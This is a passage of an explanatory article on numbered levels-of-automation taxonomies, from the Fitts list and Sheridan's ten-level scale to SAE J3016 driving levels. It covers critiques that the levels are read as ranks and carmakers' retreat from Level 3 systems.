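# Numbered levels of automation: the myths they invite and their use in system design

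## What automation levels are and where they came from

A level of automation is a numbered category that describes how a person and a machine divide a task. A levels taxonomy is a set of these categories ordered from least to most automation. Engineers have drawn up such taxonomies for undersea robots, aircraft, factories and trains, but most people know them from cars, where engineers, regulators and journalists now commonly use six levels numbered 0 to 5. These six levels come from J3016, a document first issued in January 2014 by SAE International, a professional association of vehicle engineers.

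The driverless taxis of the American company Waymo are the usual example of Level 4. In *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, an explainer for the technology site Engadget, Božović (2026) starts from that label and asks what Level 5 would take. At Level 4, the car's computer does all the real-time steering, speed control and watching of the road, which J3016 calls the dynamic driving task. Nobody on board has to be ready to take over. If the automation fails, or the car reaches the limits of the conditions its designers planned for, it has to bring itself to a stop or some other state of acceptably low risk.

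The passenger cannot infer from the level what those conditions are. Every Level 4 system has an operational design domain, the places, weather, road types and other conditions in which its designers intend it to work, and the domains of two Level 4 systems may have almost nothing in common. Developers have applied the label both to Waymo's Chrysler Pacifica minivans, which drove on public roads in Arizona, and to slow Westfield shuttles at London's Heathrow Airport, which ran on dedicated infrastructure away from the public. The level also does not measure how well a system drives or how much it relies on detailed maps and remote staff.

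### Who does what: the Fitts list

Every taxonomy of automation levels builds on an older problem called function allocation, which is deciding which of a system's functions people should perform and which machines should perform. The classic statement of the problem dates from 1951, when a group of researchers under the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed a long-range research programme for American air navigation and traffic control. They thought engineers could either build a fully automatic system and have a person monitor it, or keep human controllers in charge and give them better equipment for analysing, sending and displaying data.

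To help with the choice, the group listed what people and machines each did better, and the result became known as the Fitts list. It included six human advantages, among them detection, perception, improvisation, inductive reasoning and long-term storage of information. Machines of the day were better at speed, power, routine work, short-term storage, deductive reasoning and doing several things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and give people the rest.

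Fitts and his colleagues were more careful than the rule suggests. They pointed out that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and they recognised that cost, training, maintenance and the upkeep of human skills might also affect the decision. They also urged great caution about assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines break down. They suggested that engineers seriously consider the reverse, with machines monitoring people and stopping them from making dangerous mistakes. More than sixty years later, Level 3 of the driving scheme again expected a person to take over when the machine could not cope.

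Taken literally, the rule assigns each function to either a person or a machine. It doesn't allow for a computer that proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. By the 1970s, computers were cheap enough that engineers wanted this arrangement.

### Ten levels for undersea robots

The first well-known numbered scale appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 technical report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory. A teleoperator is a vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Divers were reaching the depths beyond which work carried serious risk, and no robot could do one-off undersea jobs entirely alone. Sheridan and Verplank therefore favoured what they called supervisory control, in which a person plans, gives commands, monitors and steps in when necessary, while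 the computer runs the machine by itself for short periods under restricted conditions.

In the same laboratory, T. L. Brooks was building a system that let an operator program a remote arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, made a half turn and pulled gently outwards. If it met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm moved back, let go and began again. Once the nut came free, control returned to the operator. This automation was modest by later standards, but it already raised the question of how much the computer should decide before consulting the person, and how much it should report afterwards.

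Sheridan and Verplank set out ten possible answers in a table. It covered a single decision step, not a whole machine or a whole job. The version that most later readers know comes from a paper of 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who shortened it. The wording differs in more places than one might expect:

| Level | Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | The shortened list of 2000 |
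|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
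| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and necessarily reports what it did | The computer acts, then necessarily reports |
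| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The computer acts and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports if it decides the person should know | The computer acts and reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer does the job if it decides that someone should, and reports if it decides to | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

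Even the definitions at the two ends of the scale changed between 1978 and 2000. At Level 1, for example, a computer carried out the work in the 1978 version but gives no assistance in the 2000 version. Anyone who cites "Level 3 on the Sheridan scale" should therefore specify which version.

The larger loss was in the layout. Beside each description, the 1978 table had a column of human functions and a column of computer functions, with arrows between them. These showed who asked for options, who supplied them, who selected one, who approved it, who started the action and who then informed whom. At Level 5, for instance, the computer selects an option, and the action starts only after the person approves it. The 2000 list shortened the descriptions and dropped the columns and arrows, so it ranked how much the computer does but no longer diagrammed the exchange between person and computer.

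The main contribution of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's paper was to split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They noted that the ten-point list applied mainly to deciding and acting. Each stage could have its own level, so a system would have a profile of four values instead of a single number. An airliner's collision-avoidance equipment shows why this is useful. Without the crew's help, it picks up signals from nearby aircraft and works out whether their paths conflict. It then recommends one manoeuvre, a climb or a descent, which the pilot normally flies by hand. Automation is high at the first two stages, middling at the decision and low at the action, so no single level describes the system well.

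A year earlier, Mica Endsley and David Kaber had published a different set of ten levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Researchers had traditionally assigned each task to either the human or the machine, and Endsley and Kaber wanted to explore intermediate levels as a way of keeping operators involved. They divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and for each level they specified whether the human, the computer or both performed each function. Their scale runs from manual control to full automation and was meant to fit fields as different as manufacturing and piloting. They offered designers divisions of labour to compare and did not tell them to aim for the highest level. The levels do not correspond to those in Sheridan and Verplank's older ten-level scale. Level 5 is "decision support"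 in Endsley and Kaber's scheme, while in Sheridan and Verplank's the computer acts once it has approval.

### The levels reach the road

By 2013 there were two schemes for classifying automation in cars. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had described a series of categories from "driver only" to "full automation". In this scheme, even a fully automated system could reach the limits of its abilities, but it would detect this and return the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published five levels, numbered 0 to 4, based mainly on what the human operator still had to do about safety-critical controls.

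SAE's committee reviewed the German scheme, adopted most of it, and added a category at the top. SAE's Level 4, "high" automation, covers systems that do all the driving within limits. Level 5, "full" automation, covers systems that can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could. NHTSA's Level 4 had covered both, so the same number meant different things in two American documents until NHTSA adopted the SAE levels in 2016. The committee also gave much more detailed definitions than its predecessors had, and it insisted that engineers automate the task of driving, not the vehicle.

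SAE hoped the standard would eliminate confusion and serve engineering, law, the media and public debate, according to OEM Off-Highway's *Automated driving levels of driving automation are defined*, a trade-press notice of the launch. The standard would also describe "categorical distinctions for a step-wise progression through the levels", a phrase that critics later picked up.

The table gives short definitions without the legal wording, following the summary by Fernández Llorca (2021) in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*. "Fallback" means what the person or the system must do when the automation fails or leaves its operational design domain.

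| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Wherever the driver chooses to drive |
| 1: Driver Assistance | System does one of the two, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver, who also supervises the system | Driver | Limited |
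| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person, who must respond to a request to intervene | Limited |
| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System, which must reach a minimal risk condition | Limited |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Any road conditions a human driver could manage |

Fernández Llorca describes the levels in terms of the driver's role. At Levels 1 and 2 the system assists the driver, at Level 3 the driver assists the system, and at Levels 4 and 5 the driver is a passenger. He finds Level 3 "rather confusing" and considers it perhaps a necessary transitional step, but not a desirable one.

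Two rules for applying the levels are easy to miss, and they matter for how people later interpreted the numbers. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) assigns a level to whichever automated feature is engaged at a given moment. A car may offer one feature for motorways and another for parking, at different levels, so it has no overall level. The standard also defines people's roles by what the design expects of them, whatever they actually do. A driver who negligently stops watching the road while a Level 1 cruise control holds the speed is still the driver under J3016.

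The scheme covers only systems that perform part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis. It excludes automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and other devices that step in for a moment. A car whose only automation is excellent emergency braking is therefore at Level 0, the same level as a car with no automation.

### Revisions, and the version in force

The committee has revised J3016 three times without changing its set of levels. In the September 2016 revision, SAE International (2016) kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of 2014 and clarified the lower levels, the scope and the supporting terms. It also introduced the term "operational design domain" and tied levels to features. By the June 2018 revision, the document had tripled in length. That revision added, among other things, a statement that the levels are names and not ranks.

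SAE worked with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on the April 2021 revision, through a joint group the two had formed in 2018. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) quotes the new introduction, which lists addressing "frequently misunderstood concepts" as one aim. The revision also gave Levels 1 and 2 a collective name, "driver support systems", which SAE International announced alongside the new text. The name might help buyers notice the difference between systems that help a driver and systems that replace one.

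One can read this record as a series of fixes to a text that people kept misusing. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a research report that SAE itself published, gives a more favorable account, in which the document changed as its community learned. But it also mentions a struggle to accommodate "hybrid visions" of driving automation.

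The April 2021 text is still in force in late 2026. The American National Standards Institute's online shop lists that version from SAE International as the most recent. The technically equivalent international document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), also remains in its first edition. A replacement is being prepared. The ISO/SAE document entered the official stage "to be revised" in June 2023, and the German standards body DIN lists a successor at the committee-draft stage, in a project that began that August.

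### The critique of 2020

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, two social researchers who had spent three years working with and interviewing developers of self-driving vehicles, published a broad attack on the SAE levels in 2020. They granted that the levels had given engineers a much-needed language. But they objected to what happened when journalists, marketers and policymakers adopted that language, and they blamed both the structure of the levels and the people who misused them.

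In Stayton and Stilgoe's view, the levels support three myths. The first is that automation increases steadily, with each new product a step towards Level 5. The second is that automation directly displaces human work, with the machine taking over a person's task and leaving the person no part in it. The third is that more automation is better. None of these claims appears in J3016. Stayton and Stilgoe argue that readers infer them from numbered steps that run from "no automation" to "full automation".

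From there, it is easy to treat the levels as a hierarchy of value or difficulty, with Level 3 less interesting and less technically challenging than Level 4, and Level 5 as the obvious goal. A 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board had made a similar complaint about levels in general, which readers mistook for "scaffolds of increasing difficulty". Stayton and Stilgoe also rejected Level 5 as a goal. They argued that a category for unconditional driving makes no sense because every real system works within constraints, and a car that copes with Phoenix would fail on the streets of Rome or New Delhi. In 2018, John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, had similarly doubted that anyone would ever achieve Level 5.

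They also saw a technical bias. Levels that lead towards autonomy draw attention and effort to what a vehicle can carry on board, such as more sensors, data and computing power, and away from digital connections between vehicles, detailed maps and smart infrastructure. They gave railways as a counterexample. London's Victoria Line has run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers on board since it opened in 1987, both with simple automation in a tightly controlled environment. J3016 includes such constraints in an operational design domain but leaves the domain's contents open.

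Another complaint is that the levels are of little use for describing how a person and a machine cooperate on the same task, because they are based on which of the two performs it. A further complaint is that developers call test vehicles "Level 4" even when a safety driver sits behind the wheel and is responsible for the car. Stayton and Stilgoe read the definitions as placing a vehicle that needs such a driver to stay safe at Level 3 at most, whatever its makers hope to build. They wanted developers and authorities to drop numbered levels and describe the conditions under which a system works, including what it needs from the road and other road users.

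Sheridan's own later writing supports the view that levels are a poor guide even for engineers. Some forty years after the undersea report, he wrote of "the difficulty, even impossibility" of turning such taxonomies into useful tools for system design.

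## Whether the numbers form a single order

Stayton and Stilgoe's three myths all start with a reader who takes the level numbers as a ranking. SAE's committee maintains that the numbers are only names, like bus route numbers. That claim is too strong as worded, but the committee is right that the numbers don't rank the levels in the ways a car buyer is most likely to have in mind.

### What a number allows one to infer

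In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what users can conclude from their numbers. On a nominal scale, such as bus route numbers, the numbers only tell categories apart, so swapping two of them loses no information if users know about the change. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, the numbers give a rank but not the distance between ranks, so any renumbering that keeps the order carries the same information. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers stand for equal amounts, so a user can change only the unit and the zero point.

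| If the levels are | "Level 4" allows a reader to infer | It does not allow a reader to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The system meets the definition of the category called 4 | That it has more of anything than a Level 3 system |
| Ordinal | It has more of some property than Level 3 and less than Level 5 | That the step from 3 to 4 is as big as the step from 2 to 3 |
| Interval | The steps are equal, so averages and differences make sense | That it is twice as automated as Level 2 |

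An average of levels is meaningful only if the levels are equally spaced. If half the cars in a fleet are driving at Level 0 and half at Level 4, the average is 2, yet nobody in the fleet is supervising a Level 2 system. Calling one car "twice as automated" as another would also require a true zero, and Level 0 isn't one because it includes cars with excellent emergency braking.

Ranking Level 4 above Level 3 also requires a property to rank them by, such as the number of functions the system performs or how little it needs from a person. An order that holds for one property may fail for another.

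### SAE's own account of its numbers

In the 2021 text of J3016, SAE International calls its levels nominal, not ordinal. The numbers run in sequence, but the committee denies that they rank systems by merit, technological sophistication or order of deployment. It also rules out fractions such as 2.5 and qualified labels such as "partial Level 4". Its example is a Level 3 feature that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop in most foreseeable conditions, but not all. The feature comes close to Level 4, but a person still has to be ready to take over, and a fractional level would obscure that.

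Yet SAE has used the phrase "step-wise progression" alongside such denials since the 2014 launch. Its leaflet, *Automated Driving*, has the phrase on the front and, on the back, a statement that the levels imply no particular order of market introduction. The 2021 text calls the levels nominal and, a few pages later, lists the step-wise progression among the improvements on the German scheme.

The tension comes from the definitions, in which each level up to Level 4 adds a function to the ones below. A Level 3 system does everything a Level 2 system does and also watches the road. Shuffling the numbers would lose that information, so by Stevens's test the scale is more than nominal. The committee could defend the narrower claim that the order of functions is not an order of merit, sophistication or deployment.

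Even the order of functions depends partly on what the committee left out. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite the exclusion of emergency braking and lane keeping assistance as one of the trade-offs in a negotiated taxonomy. If emergency braking counted as a function, a car with only emergency braking and a car with only cruise control would each have a function the other lacked, so neither would rank above the other. Similarly, a system that only steers and a system that only controls speed are both already classed as Level 1.

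The step from Level 4 to Level 5 differs in kind from the earlier ones, because it removes the limits on where and when the system can drive but adds no new function. SAE International acknowledges that the division of roles and the driving conditions are independent, and that for simplicity its taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". Its own examples include a Level 4 feature that parks a car without supervision and a Level 3 feature that drives in slow, stop-and-go motorway traffic. The parking feature ranks higher by role because it needs less from a person. But neither feature can work where the other does, so they have no order when role and conditions are considered together.

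Some possible systems fit none of the levels. A car that could drive itself on every road but relied on a person as its fallback would fit neither Level 3, which by definition has a limited domain, nor Level 5, which needs no such person. The committee asks people to state the level together with the operational design domain, a combination it calls a usage specification, but they rarely include the domain.

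### Three variables on Sheridan's ladder

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels are harder to defend as a single order, because different parts of the scale measure different properties. In the shortened list of 2000, Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, Levels 5 and 6 in whether the person has to approve the action or can only veto it, and Levels 7 to 9 in what the computer tells the person afterwards. The 1978 version of Level 10 adds the question of whether the job should be done at all.

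Each stretch of the scale makes sense as an order on its own, but systems that differ in both authority and reporting are harder to rank. Two versions of the remote arm that Brooks programmed to remove a nut could differ this way. Version A waits for the operator's approval before it starts but reports nothing afterwards, not even whether the nut came off. Version B starts without approval and reports every half turn. B is more automated in authority, but A tells the operator less, which near the top of the scale also counts as more automation. The scale puts authority first, so A is at Level 5 and B is at Level 7, and A's level doesn't show that it reports nothing.

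Systems that differ in several respects form a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others cannot. Numbered levels form a total order, in which every pair can be ranked, so anyone who assigns such levels to partially ordered systems has to invent the missing rankings.

### The airliner cockpit

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint group of American aviation bodies with members from airlines, manufacturers, a pilots' union and the Federal Aviation Administration, studied how crews manage modern flight systems. It found, in a passage quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, that several airlines had at first defined levels of automation explicitly and rigidly, in a simple hierarchy. After some experience of training and flying with these definitions, the airlines concluded that such a description "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". They rewrote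 their policies so that pilots could use whatever combination of features suited the situation.

This was because pilots select the features independently. For example, the autopilot flies the aircraft, the flight director displays steering cues for the pilot, and the autothrottle adjusts engine power. If each of these three can be on or off, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations, which make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs.

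One configuration is clearly more automated than another if it includes everything that is on in the other and something else besides. To count these pairs, note that each feature can be off in both configurations, on in both, or on only in the larger one. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities. In 8 of them the two configurations are identical, which leaves 19 ordered pairs. The other 9 have no order:

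| Comparison | Pairs with no order |
|---|---|
| One feature against one other | Autopilot and flight director; autopilot and autothrottle; flight director and autothrottle |
| Two features against a different two | Autopilot with flight director and autopilot with autothrottle; autopilot with flight director and flight director with autothrottle; autopilot with autothrottle and flight director with autothrottle |
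| One feature against the other two | Autopilot and flight director with autothrottle; flight director and autopilot with autothrottle; autothrottle and autopilot with flight director |

An airline could still write a ladder by adding one feature at a time, from everything off to everything on. The three features can be added in six different orders, and each order skips four of the eight configurations. Ranking configurations by the number of features turned on would include all eight, but it would put the autopilot alone, which steers the aircraft, below the flight director with the autothrottle, which leaves the steering to the pilot.

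Adding features increases the share of configuration pairs that have no order. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also mentions the flight management system, the computer that holds the planned route. With four features there are 16 configurations and 120 pairs, of which 55 have no order. With five features, more than half the pairs have no order. These counts apply only if pilots can use every combination, which a particular aircraft may not allow. They also leave out the modes within each feature, which matter in practice because the group lists errors in selecting them in 27 per cent of the accidents it reviewed.

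The airlines' change of mind is limited evidence, because the number of airlines is given only as "several" and nobody compared crews who had numbered levels with crews who did not. Still, these airlines had written levels into their own rules and had good reason to keep them if they worked. Jamieson and Skraaning saw similar difficulties in the process industries, where plants combine so many protections, controllers and scripts that assigning the whole plant to an ordinal level becomes "a speculative endeavour".

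### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Counting features assumes that a single machine can at least be called more or less autonomous. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) questions even this, because "autonomy" has two everyday senses. A machine can have a lot of self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of itself, but little self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, and the reverse is also possible.

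Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more on their own than NASA let them do. A mistake would have had serious consequences, and NASA did not fully trust the advanced capabilities, so a sizeable team of engineers managed the rovers closely from Earth. The rovers' self-sufficiency was higher than their self-directedness, and the result was under-reliance on the technology. The opposite error is over-trust, where people leave a machine free to act in a situation it can't handle. A closely managed rover and an incompetent robot left to act freely can't be ranked by overall autonomy, because the rover is more self-sufficient and the robot is more self-directed.

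Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that levels "aren't consistently ordinal". They give no units for either dimension, and their rover case, only a few sentences long, illustrates the distinction without measuring anything. Their argument is also not wholly independent of the cockpit finding, since David Woods, one of the four authors, sat on the flight deck working group. A US Defense Science Board report, which they discuss at length, had already recommended that the Pentagon stop debating definitions of levels.

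The distinction between self-directedness and self-sufficiency helps with the disagreement over test cars. Stayton and Stilgoe put a car that needs a safety driver at Level 3 at most, but the 2021 text contradicts this reading. SAE International holds that manufacturers assign a level according to what they intend the finished feature to do, that no set of tests can conclusively verify the level, and that a test driver's supervision does not turn a Level 4 design into Level 2. A safety driver makes the car less self-directed, and the need for one may well show that the car is not yet very self-sufficient. The level stays at 4 regardless, because it describes a plan for dividing the work. Describing that plan is legitimate, but a passer-by who sees "Level 4" on a test car is likely to think it describes what the car can do now.

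### How people read the numbers

Carmakers' vocabulary is some of the best evidence that professionals read the levels as ranks. Many in the industry speak of "Level 2+", although SAE's rules don't allow qualified levels. S&P Global, a market analysis company, applies the label to systems comparable to Navigate on Autopilot, a Tesla feature that became the model for advanced driver assistance in China. It reports that some manufacturers are holding back Level 3 products because regulators have not settled who is liable, and that many are using vehicle designs that allow a later software upgrade from L2+ to L3. The plus sign would make little sense if the numbers were only names, like those of bus routes. People who use the label evidently think some products fall between Levels 2 and 3.

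On a milder reading, the plus sign only ranks products within Level 2. It can still mislead a buyer, because a driver who has to supervise the system has the same duties under J3016 as in any other Level 2 car.

Evidence about the general public is thinner. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) reports three online surveys run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and staff of the magazine publisher Consumer Reports. They analysed answers from 292 licensed drivers who owned a vehicle, had at least five years' experience and drove at least once a week. Of these, 111 saw SAE's names with definitions close to SAE's own, and 181 saw one of three sets of alternative names with definitions in plainer language. Everyone saw six types of automation in random order and, for each type, ticked which tasks they would have to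 perform themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an emergency, or none of these. The researchers scored each response out of 5, giving one point for every box correctly ticked or left blank.

The average score was 2.77, compared with the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each box. People did best near the ends of the range, with names such as "No Driving Automation", "Assisted Driving" and "Driverless", and worse in between. Plainer wording did not reliably help. Seppelt and colleagues compared SAE's name for each type with the best-scoring alternative, which slightly favours the alternatives. The alternative did significantly better for two types and significantly worse for two, with no significant difference for the other two. The hardest type was a car that drives itself only in some conditions, for which the alternative names scored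 between 1.35 and 1.62.

The respondents were not typical car buyers, as their average age was above 60 and they were interested in the research centre's websites. More importantly, the survey items gave the names and definitions of the levels but left out the numbers. The results therefore show that people are unsure who does what in the middle of the range, but not that the numbers cause the confusion or that people read them as ranks. Removing the numbers would not remove the order, because "partial", "high" and "full" are words of degree. The researchers later proposed a simple division into "driving" and "riding", but did not test it in these surveys.

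To test this directly, an experimenter could give three groups the same definitions, labelled with numbers for one group, unordered names for another and shuffled letters for the third, and then ask which system is safer, more advanced or more worth buying. If only the numbered group ranked the systems consistently, the ranking would come from the numbers. If all three groups did, it would come from the definitions.

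In *Talking about automated vehicles*, Hopkins and Schwanen (2021) follow the levels as discussion of automated vehicles spread from engineers to lawyers, insurers, planners and policymakers. They argue that the levels have "performative" effects, meaning that a way of describing a technology can also shape what people do about it. They think the levels have helped keep the discussion technical and in the hands of experts. That could be true even if every reader knew that the numbers were nominal. Their argument is about which questions people ask, so it can't replace evidence of what people infer from the label "Level 4".

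The chair of SAE's J3016 committee is less worried, and says in SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that the simplified public version "does a pretty good job" and has drawn few complaints, and that people in the industry need to read the full document. Having so few complaints is weak reassurance, since people who misunderstand a chart rarely realize that they have misunderstood it.

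### The order by human responsibility

The best defence of the numbers is that they rank how much a person is meant to do while the feature is operating. SAE International distinguishes three roles: driver at Levels 0 to 2, "fallback-ready user" at Level 3 and passenger at Levels 4 and 5. The fallback-ready user has to respond to a request to take over, and also to an obvious fault, such as a broken suspension, without waiting for a request. The duties shrink at each change of role, so the levels form a true ordinal scale with three ranks, in which levels that share a role are tied.

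Such an order is useful to a driver, an insurer or a court. SAE has built its public chart around the division that matters most to someone in the driver's seat, which falls between Level 2 and Level 3. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the chart uses blue and green to separate technologies that require human supervision from those that do not, so a reader who remembers only the colours has learned that difference.

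But the order applies only to the feature in use. Someone whose car has a Level 4 motorway feature is a passenger on the motorway and has to drive again after the exit. The responsible person also doesn't have to be in the car, because the fallback at Level 3 can be a remote operator. Three ranks aren't enough to justify six numbers, since a person's role is the same at Levels 1 and 2, and at Levels 4 and 5, though both distinctions may matter for other reasons.

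The order of the levels also doesn't match the number of tasks a person has to do. Seppelt and colleagues listed a driver's tasks at each SAE level, including those that automation adds, such as monitoring the system and deciding when its use is appropriate. A driver has five tasks with no automation (Level 0) but six with partial automation (Level 2), because the system takes over steering and speed control while the driver takes on three kinds of supervision. The count then falls to three at Level 3 and one at Level 4. It is only a rough measure of how much the driver has to do, since tasks differ in effort.

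## Whether automation rises step by step and gets harder at each step

People who read the levels as a ladder tend to conclude that companies will deploy systems in the order of the levels, that each level is harder to engineer than the one below, and that development ends at the top level. Each conclusion can be true or false regardless of the others. A company might skip a level it could easily build because nobody would buy it, and the top level might be the hardest to engineer even if nobody is working toward it. SAE's committee denies that its numbers rank systems by order of deployment or technological sophistication, so evidence against these conclusions counts against a common reading of J3016 more than against its text.

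### Mindell's case against linear progress

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the idea that automation advances steadily in his book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), calling it the myth of linear progress. Hathaway's review, also titled *Our Robots, Ourselves*, quotes his definition of the myth, the idea that technology moves from direct human involvement to remote presence and then to fully autonomous robots.

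Mindell takes his cases from places that are hard or dangerous for people to reach. He knows the undersea cases first-hand, and in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, an extract from the book, Mindell (2015) recalls going to the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole in 1988 to look for a job. Crewed submersibles, remotely operated vehicles and autonomous vehicles did not replace one another in turn, and oceanographers went on using all three. Predator drones have no crew on board, but crews still operate them remotely. According to another review, Publishers Weekly's *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell found that drone crews experience combat at a distance as immersive and harrowing, and that geologists at mission control feel that the Mars rovers are extensions of their own bodies.

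In a talk transcribed on the language-learning site VoiceTube, Mindell says the engineers of the Apollo computer expected its interface to need only two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. The astronauts ended up with many carefully designed instruments and controls. He thinks engineers often add human controls at critical moments as a system moves from the laboratory to the field. A project can therefore move to a lower level of automation as it matures.

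Mindell told MIT News that he was not arguing from first principles and had "40 years' worth of examples". But he chose the examples, and most are expensive missions with expert operators and surroundings that nobody fully knew in advance. A taxi company that makes the same kinds of trips every day has a much stronger reason to remove the driver. Mindell also applied the lesson to cars. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2015 that he doubted the course Google and others were taking towards cars without human supervision, and that he expected people to stay in the loop. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. He could reply that remote staff still help its cars, but his forecast looks weaker than his historical evidence. That evidence does show that people don't always move away from the machine first and then disappear.

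The later attack on the SAE levels also builds on Mindell's argument. Mindell was an adviser on Stayton's master's thesis, *Driverless dreams* (2015), which examines how the media and many researchers came to treat complete autonomy as the most valuable future for cars, or even the only one worth discussing. Stayton and Stilgoe extended Mindell's argument when they listed their myths five years later, so their agreement with him is not independent support.

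### Trains, taxis and the order of deployment

Railways automated early, without each line moving up through a series of levels. The industry has its own scale of four Grades of Automation, and Stayton and Stilgoe's two London examples, the Victoria line of 1968 and the Docklands Light Railway of 1987, are at different grades. The Victoria line has not worked its way up to running without cab staff, though it has had almost sixty years to do so.

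The Docklands trains could run without drivers from the start because they have the track to themselves. They show that automation doesn't always rise step by step, but the SAE levels, defined in J3016, cover only road vehicles. Cars have to share the road, so their automation might still follow the steps.

Cars haven't followed the levels in order either. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, date Waymo's commercial Level 4 service in San Francisco to August 2023, after years of pilots there and in Phoenix. Waymo did not sell a Level 3 car first. The closest it came was testing with safety drivers, but they have to watch the road all the time, and a Level 3 user does not.

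In the United States, passengers could pay for a Level 4 ride months before anyone could buy a Level 3 car. Fortune (2024) reported in April that Mercedes-Benz had begun to sell cars there with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the person in the driver's seat does something else. Drive Pilot worked only in daylight, below 40 miles per hour, and on freeways in California and Nevada that Mercedes had approved. Germany had approved the system in December 2021, so Level 3 did come first there in regulatory approval.

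InsideEVs reported in January 2026 that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot, still the only certified Level 3 system in the United States, out of the updated S-Class. Mercedes is replacing it with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it calls "Level 2++". The new system can drive a trip from start to finish, including city streets, junctions and traffic lights, but the driver must always watch the road. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected owners in California will get it in December 2026 and the rest of the country in spring 2027.

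Mercedes, one of the first companies to sell a Level 3 system, was still planning another in February 2026, for speeds of up to 81 miles per hour, according to the trade magazine WardsAuto. By November its plans had changed. 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Jörg Burzer, Mercedes's chief technology officer, now wants to improve Level 2 and then go straight to Level 4. This would skip Level 3, which Fernández Llorca had called a perhaps necessary transition. Burzer expects production cars at Level 4 only after 2030, though Mercedes is already testing S-Class robotaxis in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese company Momenta.

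Other carmakers have also scaled back their Level 3 plans. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW is leaving its Level 3 assistant out of the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, though development continues. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (快科技, 2026) reports that Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready to deploy, then shelved it before any customer could buy it. The reported reasons were cost, technical challenges and uncertain demand.

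Buyers had reasons to hesitate over Drive Pilot, which cost between 5,000 and 9,000 euros in Germany, or 2,500 dollars a year in the United States, and worked best in slow traffic. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, even a version that could reach 95 km/h attracted too few customers because it came with many restrictions and the driver had to be ready to take over within seconds. In the United States, it also needed approval state by state. Most of this is evidence about demand. A carmaker would probably rather blame demand than its own engineering, so demand may not be the whole explanation, but these withdrawals alone don't show that Level 3 is harder to build than Level 4.

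### Ten seconds' notice

Level 3 can arguably be harder than Level 4 because it relies on a person when the car needs help. Until then, a Level 3 car and a Level 4 car may look identical from the driver's seat. Relying on a person works only if the car gives enough warning, the person understands the traffic again, and someone or something is in control if the person does not respond.

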